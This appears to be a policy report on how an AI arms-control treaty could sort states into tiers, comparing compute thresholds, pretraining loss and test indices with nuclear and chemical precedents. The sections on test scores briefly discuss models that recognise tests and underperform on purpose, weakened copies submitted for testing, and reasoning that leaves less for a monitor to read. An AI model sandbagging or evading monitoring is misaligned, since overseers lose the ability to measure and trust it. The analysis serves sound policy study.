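Under Article VIII of the NPT, a third of the parties can call a conference to consider an amendment. A majority of all parties, or 96 of 191, must approve the text, and a majority must then ratify it. Both majorities must include every nuclear-weapon State and every party that was on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal was sent out. The Board has 35 members, including the five nuclear-weapon States and usually India, which is not a party to the treaty. With India on the Board, as many as 34 governments can each block an amendment, either by voting against it or by never ratifying it.

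Even a successful amendment to the NPT would bind only the parties that ratified it. If the amendment moved the cutoff date to admit India, India could become a nuclear-weapon State for those parties while remaining a non-nuclear-weapon State for the rest. The CWC's simplified procedure avoids this problem because a new Schedule replaces the old one for all parties on the same day.

It is also hard to think of a change that all the necessary governments would accept. Moving the cutoff date to include India would require China to vote to raise a rival's status. Taking nuclear-weapon-state status away from Britain would require Britain's consent. Creating a third class for the later nuclear powers would require the approval of non-nuclear states on the Board, many of which gave up the option of building a bomb on the understanding that there would be no such class.

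The parties have never amended the treaty. When the definition has caused trouble, governments have worked around it, through the Lisbon Protocol for the Soviet successor states and the suppliers' waiver for India's trade. A drafter who makes a definition impossible to change should expect governments to press for changes to related rules.

### Easy to update or hard to bend

If governments can easily revise a criterion to keep up with technology, they can also revise it to suit a customer or an ally. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not gained that status because nobody has the power to make an exception to the date. The same rigidity can do harm where a treaty depends on every state in a class. The Test-Ban Treaty, for example, cannot enter into force until all 44 states on a fixed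 list have ratified it.

The CWC handles this best, by making the Schedules fairly easy to change and the definition of a chemical weapon very hard to change. A mistake in a list cannot make a weapon legal. But the Novichoks were a favourable case, because the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful use for them, so no industry had a reason to lobby against the listing. A proposal to lower the tonnage thresholds for ordinary chemical plants would meet much more resistance under the same procedure.

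The MTCR works in nearly the opposite way. Its text is very hard to change, but each partner can reinterpret it for its own exports. An update that most partners want can stall for years, while the partner with the most to sell can act on its own interpretation. The partners have sometimes agreed on a change, as with the test of intended use in 1993.

A simple procedure for revising a criterion does not guarantee that anybody will use it. The IAEA has kept its 8 kg figure for plutonium, although it could revise it without amending a treaty. The CWC's deadlines seem to have mattered more than the ease of the procedure, since they required each body to act on the Novichok proposals by a certain date.

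The numbers of months in the table depend partly on the starting date chosen. Western governments had known about the Novichoks for about two decades before the Salisbury attack.

| Change | Who decides | Vote needed | Months from problem to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Novichoks to the CWC's Schedule 1 | The Executive Council, then all parties if one objects | No objection within 90 days; otherwise consensus or two-thirds of those voting | 27, from the Salisbury attack to entry into force |
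| Moving slower drones to MTCR Category II by agreement | All 35 partners | Consensus | No agreement |
| Treating slower drones as Category II in American exports | The United States | None | 28, from the detailed proposal to the new policy |
| Exempting India from the suppliers' safeguards rule | The 45 members at the time | Consensus | 38, from Bush's promise to the waiver |
| Amending the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon State | All parties, then their national ratification procedures | A majority that includes every nuclear-weapon State and every party on the IAEA Board | No change in the 630 months since India's first test |

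## What can be measured for AI tiers: compute, loss and test scores

An agreement that sorted states into tiers by their AI would need a way to compare AI models. Drafters could use the computing power used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, or its test scores. Several laws already use training compute. In late 2026 two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued publicly about using text prediction to limit development, and published figures that companies usually keep secret.

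### Training compute and the lines now in law

A developer can work out training compute from a model's design. The usual approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it trains on. Training a hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

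Chip records give a second estimate of training compute. Suppose a data centre has 25,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of capacity. They do 10¹⁹ operations a second in total, so they would train the invented model in 42 days and take 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector who had both sets of records could check one against the other. From outside the building, an inspector could estimate the number of chips but could not tell whether they had trained one large model or ten small ones.

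The invented model's training compute is above the European Union's threshold and below California's. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges it equally capable. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese AI news site. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

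Kumar and Manning (2025) point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, can raise or lower its threshold. California's threshold is set by statute, so changing it takes a new law, although SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates every year from 2027. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised the state to update the threshold's value and, if necessary, replace the metric itself.

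### How many models a fixed line catches

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and two with more than 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning forecast how these counts would grow. They assumed that computing power for AI would increase about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023.

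| Line | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast has two years to run, and outsiders will find it hard to score. Most developers do not publish their training compute, so any count depends on estimates. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated its compute. If that is true of other companies, fewer models are above each line than the estimates suggest. The forecast also counts more models than the EU's law covers, because it includes some that developers release only outside the EU.

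A drafter could avoid a growing list of covered models by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. Regulators could plan for that workload, but someone would have to know the size of the largest run. A relative threshold also rises as the leading developers spend more, so models would fall below it without having become any safer.

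### Capable models below the line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the figure covers later stages of training as well as the first. A reply on the same page notes that the largest Claude models may still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

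According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks that a developer with no limits on its research speed might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. A state with such a developer could be in the lowest tier of an agreement based on California's threshold.

Anthropic supported SB 53 with its training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that the higher threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's own models than of most rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, though the efficiency claim also makes Anthropic look good to customers.

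Better algorithms explain much of the gap between compute and ability. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a given ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the amount it needs after t years is:

10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

| Years from now | Sixfold yearly gain | Threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
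| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

At the sixfold rate, a model as capable as one just over California's compute threshold today would fall under the EU's threshold in about 15 months. If the true rate were only threefold, this would take about 25 months. The IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium is based on physics and has not drifted in this way.

Lowering the line sixfold every year would keep it at the same level of ability, but would soon become impractical. By the third year the line would be at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, only about one and a half times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Many companies and universities could exceed that, and inspectors would have to look at all of them.

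Computing power is still important. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for producing training data as well as for the final run. A state's total stock of advanced chips may therefore indicate what it can do better than the size of its largest training run does. But backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for proposed treaties that depend on monitoring large clusters, since a hidden cluster too small to attract attention might be enough.

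### Computing power spent when a model is used

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power each time the model runs, so that it can reason at greater length or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold, the 10²⁶ threshold in a since-revoked American executive order, and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them covers this use of computing power.

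Leaving out the compute used to run a model could be a large omission. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training FLOP when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model makes up the difference with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. Ansari also lists three other ways around a training threshold, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model. Unlike spending more compute when the model runs, all three require some further training compute.

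Regulators could try to measure use instead. Cloud companies already record which customers use their chips, and Ansari found that 15 of 20 possible methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting use rely on technology that large providers already sell. But none of the 20 was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, which is the kind of state a treaty on tiers would target. Records of use also reveal much more about ordinary people than records of training do, so even a willing government might have trouble sharing them.

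### Pretraining loss

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. If p were always one half, the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most methods in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining. A measure of pretraining would then cover a wide range of abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test. It would also give warning before later stages of training begin.

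Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by using a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732.

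The loss might soon fall from 0.732 to 0.70. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The drop to 0.70 would take 17 months at the old rate and two and a half months at the new one.

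Nobody has established what caused the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that two years of delayed OpenAI research arrived at once after earlier attempts to scale up pretraining had failed. If so, the fast rate may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, because OpenAI used a small sample of its own computer code and newer models train on more code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text. A treaty would need a larger sample of text that did not belong to any of the companies being measured.

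### Kaplan's three drawbacks

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data and published Anthropic's in return. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit by itself.

One limitation is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a grading system rewards good results. The table lists the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The figures are from 机器之心.

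| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In Anthropic's own figures, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Under a treaty that used loss alone, OpenAI would have appeared to make almost no progress in that time.

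Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a cap on loss would leave untouched. The study used 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, the index score rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall, a ratio of 52 per cent with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75. If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov stresses is uncertain, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. The effect could well be smaller, because developers under a real cap would put more effort into the other stages.

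Kaplan's next objection is that developers can easily make the loss look worse. They could change the settings at the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or use a method that generates text in a different way. The finished model could be as good as before, and customers would not notice the change because they do not buy models for their low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

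Auditors would catch that trick easily. For subtler ones, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training programs and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden. They admit that it may be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company could have an honest reason to change its training method. This is harder than measuring a missile's range, because the MTCR's definition of range does not have to be rewritten when missile designs change.

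Kaplan's last objection is that a cap might make models less safe. Developers would probably use smaller pretrained models and much heavier reinforcement learning, where a flaw in one of thousands of practice tasks can teach a model bad behaviour. Anthropic compared four models given the same later training, and its automated score for misbehaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

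OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too. Evidence from four models, all from one company, isn't enough to determine which danger is greater. The argument about blind spots is much stronger, because both companies' data support it.

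Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap as one part of a wider set of limits. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the cap stopped them from using. A company or state that broke the agreement, or stole the algorithms, could then catch up very quickly. Most other caps, including one on training compute, would have the same problem.

### Comparing models that divide text differently

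Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens in different ways. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Smaller tokens are easier to predict, so an Anthropic model looks closer to any fixed loss limit.

Take an invented passage of 1,000 words:

| | Model A | Model B |
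|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total loss | 1,040 | 1,170 |
| Loss per word | 1.04 | 1.17 |

Model B has the lower loss per token but predicts the passage less well. Dividing the total loss by the number of words, or better, the number of characters, removes the problem. Ivanov made this kind of correction. OpenAI staff replied to Manheim that the adjustment was not hard.

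The rule itself has to include the adjustment, however. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Anyone who compared these directly with a limit of 0.70 would conclude that Anthropic had crossed it more than three years earlier, with a model primitive by current standards. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily assemble one set of text for all the companies. It would then need access to the pretrained models, which companies rarely give outsiders.

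### Test scores and combined indices

A test comes closest to a capability criterion, since it records what a finished model can do after every stage of training. Anyone can run one on a released model. The trouble is that single tests wear out, because models soon get nearly everything right and the scores stop rising. Combined indices get round this by placing easy and hard tests on one scale. They typically assume that a model's expected score on a test follows a curve:

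score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. On a hypothetical test with D = 140 and a = 0.1, models with abilities of 140, 150 and 160 would score 50, 73 and 88 per cent.

The equal steps from 140 to 150 to 160 come from the assumed curve. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. A tier boundary at 150 would therefore not have a physical meaning, as a missile range of 300 km does. It could still be useful if the drafters first decided which abilities worried them and then checked how models with those abilities scored. They would have to repeat this whenever Epoch added tests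 to the index, because new results can change the scores of old models.

Past trends in an index are also a risky basis for setting future boundaries. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the top score on the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but only because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. A drafter who had applied the overall trend to each company or country would have been wrong about most of them.

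### How much computing power a test allows

A model's test score depends on what the testers let it do. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 20 per cent of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct answer. The same model then scores 20 per cent with one attempt, 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵) with five, and 99 per cent with 20.

Real test results also vary with the rules. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no speed-up on an index built from a test called WeirdML V2, although progress on other measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training their models for such tight conditions.

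This may also explain why OpenAI's loss curve bent sharply in 2026 while the combined indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output. METR proposed it in a short note that had less review than its usual research.

A criterion based on scores would thus have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the budget, much as the MTCR's annex defines range by the flight path that takes a missile furthest. For a model, that would mean using the setup that gets the most out of it, but nobody can be sure of having found that setup, and next year's best may not exist yet. Anthropic's comparison of companies tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one, so the three-point gap between Claude Fable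 5.2, at 179.4, and GPT-6.2 Astra, at 176.4, means very little.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a missile, an AI model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Recent models have become better at telling safety tests from ability tests, often because a simulated environment looks fake. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as pretraining improves. A model that recognised a test for a dangerous ability could do badly on purpose, and its developer might not know.

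A developer could also deliberately make its model score low. Kaplan thinks this is less likely than with loss, because a company would have to damage its product or lie, and auditors can detect lies more easily. This is a fair point about companies that sell their models, but a government laboratory with a military model has no customers to lose and could submit a weakened copy for testing while keeping the original.

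Honest testing is also becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in the title of their November 2026 study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

Outsiders usually test the models a company has released, which may not be its most capable. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on its index, about seven points above Fable 5.2, a larger gap than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have access much like an employee's and could test such models before release. Anthropic wants them to track loss as an early warning, together with a combined index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies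 made that promise voluntarily, and no state has made a similar one for its own laboratories.

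## Drafting an AI tier rule from these precedents

Published proposals for an AI agreement mostly classify training runs and computer chips. They also divide states into classes, but usually as a by-product, so a drafter who wants tiers has to assemble the criterion from parts.

### What drafters have proposed

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took principles from the NPT and the CWC and proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans until they can do so safely, has produced a much fuller text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Before a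 run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state would have to hand over the code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. No government can recall those copies, so the draft limits how far people may improve them.

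The draft also requires states to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner who stays under the chip limit therefore cannot easily break the training ban, much as the CWC's limit on the size of reaction vessels supports its one-tonne limit on nerve agents.

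Scher and colleagues wanted to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they settled for compute as "an available proxy". In an emergency, the head of the draft agreement's technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. In that respect the draft has two classes of state, and it defines the upper class by naming those two countries.

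*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) instead divides states by their conduct. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check that states follow them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state could join the upper tier by complying, whereas the NPT's fixed cutoff date prevents states from joining its upper tier later. The proposal also sets a training compute threshold of around 10²⁶ FLOP, above which models would need risk assessments and tests.

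These proposals contain much less detail about how an agreement would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and finds none that specified the conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose and could lapse. Most of the treaties' exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early.

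Finke then graded possible conditions for raising a compute cap. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it isn't tied to whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would be the most accurate condition, though there is no agreed way to measure it. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A state could leave on four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

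### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

All of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, and many people think they should not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the usual objections. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, and it changes faster than institutions do. Private companies lead AI development. Governments have no shared experience like Hiroshima to make them agree on the danger. Anyone can copy a trained model once its developer publishes it, which has no nuclear equivalent.

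Belfield answers the point about software by noting that training a leading model takes expensive chips, buildings and electricity, and that very few companies can supply the chips. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This is a good answer for the largest training runs, but it assumes that such runs remain necessary. Belfield concedes that significant improvements in algorithms would make the proposals "much less motivating".

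Events have since weakened that assumption. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the scale of pretraining was becoming a worse basis for rules, because companies were getting better results from reasoning at the time of use. Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP supports that warning. The forum user backslashN called the disclosure bad news for treaties. One reply concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Another said that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which may still be more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a fair point, but it relies on guesses about models whose developers do not publish how much compute they used.

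Agreement about the danger has grown slightly. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the head of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, in case that became necessary. But these signatories work for companies, and a treaty would need the agreement of governments.

The most careful case for the analogy is an older paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which examined how well nuclear verification had worked. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failure, but weaker earlier systems did fail. The IAEA's original safeguards under the NPT concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, most seriously in Iraq before 1991.

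Baker concluded that verifying AI training could become no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors had already managed. This would require preparing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete system whose powers could grow. The argument covers only training that needs thousands of specialised chips, so it has the same weakness as Belfield's. Baker also admitted that AI has nothing like the particles that centrifuges scatter, which inspectors can detect from some distance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that experts can check nuclear measurements against objective standards, but that no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm.

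Hatz offers a different defence, arguing that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. Finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is useful in itself.

### Three invented states

Suppose that in mid-2029 a treaty uses a combined test index on which a score of 200 marks a model that could carry out a major cyberattack by itself. The drafters want the top tier to include every state that has such a model.

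| | Avaria | Belland | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Largest training run in the past two years | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Best score before 1 January 2027 | 150 | 145 | 178 |
| Best released model now | 185 | 196 | 180 |
| Best unreleased model now | 188 | 203 | 181 |

Of Avaria, Belland and Corvia, only Belland belongs in the top tier. Avaria has bought many chips but uses them badly. Belland has few chips, but its engineers are very efficient. Corvia led the world on the treaty's reference date but has improved little since.

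If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of capacity, Belland's best run took all its chips 87 days. With Belland's methods, Corvia could repeat the run in 12 days and Avaria in 21 hours. Avaria would need longer in practice, because training does not divide perfectly across two million chips, but stealing those methods would still put it in the top tier.

### Six designs and five questions

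The table puts the designs from earlier regimes to the questions in the opening section, using the AI version of each.

| Design | Does it limit the danger? | Does the link last? | Can outsiders observe it? | How cheap is it to stay under? | Who should be able to change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated event: a high score before 2027 | Only at the date | No | Yes, for released models | Cheap before the date: keep the model secret | Nobody |
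| Material quantity: chips or training compute | Partly | No | Large sites, yes; training runs, hardly | Cheap for an efficient developer | A technical body, often |
| Performance limit: a test score | Yes | Yes, if testers renew the tests | Only with access | Cheap: submit a weakened copy | A technical body, often |
| Attribution: one model's score counts for all its versions | Yes, with some overcounting | Mostly | Yes, after one good test | Harder, because every version counts | A technical body |
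| List plus purpose test | The purpose test does | The purpose test does | The list, yes; the purpose, no | Cheap for the list | A technical body for the list, all parties for the purpose |
| Rank by industry | Weakly | It updates itself | Mostly | Cheap: use another state's data centres | All parties |

The NPT's closing date would work badly in an AI tier rule. It did some good in 1967 because a nuclear arsenal lasts for decades and a state could gain nothing by testing later. Leadership in AI can change within a year, so a fixed date would keep Corvia in the top tier long after anyone had reason to worry about it. It would also be hard to get states to accept a date. Hatz recounts how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy, because it appeared to lock in the American lead. China would probably see an AI cutoff date the same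 way. A drafter can still keep the NPT's principle that a state should not be rewarded for crossing the line.

Chips resemble plutonium in that they are physical, few factories make them, and inspectors can count them. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Inspectors can therefore use a compute threshold to decide where to look, but it goes out of date too quickly to determine a state's class.

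Test scores measure the danger better than anything else on the list. Finke points out that performance limits might not need conditions for relaxing them, because they would measure the risk directly. But developers often learn what a model can do only once it exists, and by then somebody could steal it. A government can also test a missile's range once and rely on the figure for years, whereas new software can make an existing model more capable after it has been tested. A performance limit therefore needs repeat tests, as well as an earlier trigger so that testers know which models to expect.

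The attribution rule from SALT II works better for AI than for missiles in one respect, because copies of a model are identical, while copies of a missile vary slightly and the same type could carry one warhead or several. If one version of a model passes the danger line, a treaty can reasonably presume that every version built on the same pretrained model could do so. This includes versions that refuse dangerous requests, since further training can often undo the refusals. The presumption should not extend to other developers in the same country, who may not have the methods.

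The CWC's Schedules depend on some chemicals having almost no peaceful use. AI models can't be separated that way, because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software so that someone can fix them can also find them for an attacker. A list of banned models would either be empty or include the most useful products on the market. Lists can still be used for narrower purposes. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body approve exceptions for self-driving cars and medical technology, and would keep a list of permitted training techniques.

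The CWC's purpose test transfers to AI better than its lists do, because it does not depend on how a developer built the model. Since inspectors can't observe a purpose, Scher and colleagues propose that the parties presume any developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This is unfair to a developer who miscounts, but it lets inspectors check records instead of judging intentions.

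Ranking states by industry never requires a new threshold, and data centres are easier to compare than the nuclear industries that the IAEA's founders argued about. But a ranking by chips measures what a state could do with good methods, which Avaria lacks. Large companies also rent computing power across borders, so the state with the chips may not control the models. The experience of the IAEA and the OPCW suggests that governments would still insist on some discretion if the ranking carried a vote.

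### Four rules and their errors

Four of these designs are simple enough to apply directly to the invented states.

| Rule for the top tier | Avaria | Belland | Corvia | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 170 or more before 1 January 2027 | Out | Out (wrong) | In (wrong) | 2 |
| Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in the past two years | In (wrong) | Out (wrong) | Out | 2 |
| Has one of the two largest stocks of chips | In (wrong) | Out (wrong) | In (wrong) | 3 |
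| Has released a model that scores 200 or more | Out | Out (wrong) | Out | 1 |

The test rule makes the fewest errors, but like the other three it misses Belland, the only state with a dangerous model. It places no state in its top tier. An error count gives a missed danger the same weight as a needless inspection, and few drafters would agree with that.

The number of errors also depends on the treaty's purpose. Suppose the drafters worry less about who has a dangerous model today than about who could repeat Belland's training run within three months if its methods leaked. All three states then belong in the top tier, and every "out" in the table is an error. The chip rule now makes one error and the first two rules still make two each, while the test rule, previously the best, is now the worst with three. Drafters should therefore decide which of these dangers the tiers are meant to address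 before arguing about numbers.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would cover all three states, with two false positives under the original aim and no false negatives. The lower threshold would be a poor way to assign heavy duties but a reasonable way to decide whose models to test.

### A two-step draft

The CWC separates these jobs, with tonnages for reporting and inspection and a purpose test for the ban. An AI rule on the same pattern might read:

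1. Each party reports every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts, counting all stages of training and any compute used to produce training data. It also reports every site with more than 300 advanced chips.
2. The agency tests each reported model, including versions that the developer does not release. An annex fixes the tools, the number of attempts and the budget.
3. A party is in Tier 1 if any model for which it is responsible scores 200 or more, in Tier 2 if it has only lower-scoring reported models, and in Tier 3 if it has none. A model's score counts for all versions of it.
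4. A party that trains, adapts or acquires a model of any size in order to attack essential services or make weapons of mass destruction takes on the duties of Tier 1. The parties presume such a purpose if they find an unreported run above the line, unless the party can show an honest mistake.
5. The agency reviews the reporting line and the boundary score every 1 March and 1 September. A change takes effect after 60 days unless a third of the parties object. Only an amendment can change clause 4.

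A state in Tier 1 would have to accept resident inspectors and get approval before starting large training runs. It would receive no extra votes and no right to block amendments, so the state would gain nothing under the treaty by reaching Tier 1.

All three invented states would have to report. Testers who saw every model would put Belland in Tier 1 and the other two in Tier 2, as the drafters originally intended. Avaria's huge stock of chips would not affect its tier but would appear in its report, so the other parties would at least know how quickly it could catch up.

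Workload is the first practical worry, since dozens of models had passed the reporting line by mid-2025 and there must be far more now. The agency could give each new model a short screening test and reserve the full test for models that score within 15 points of the boundary.

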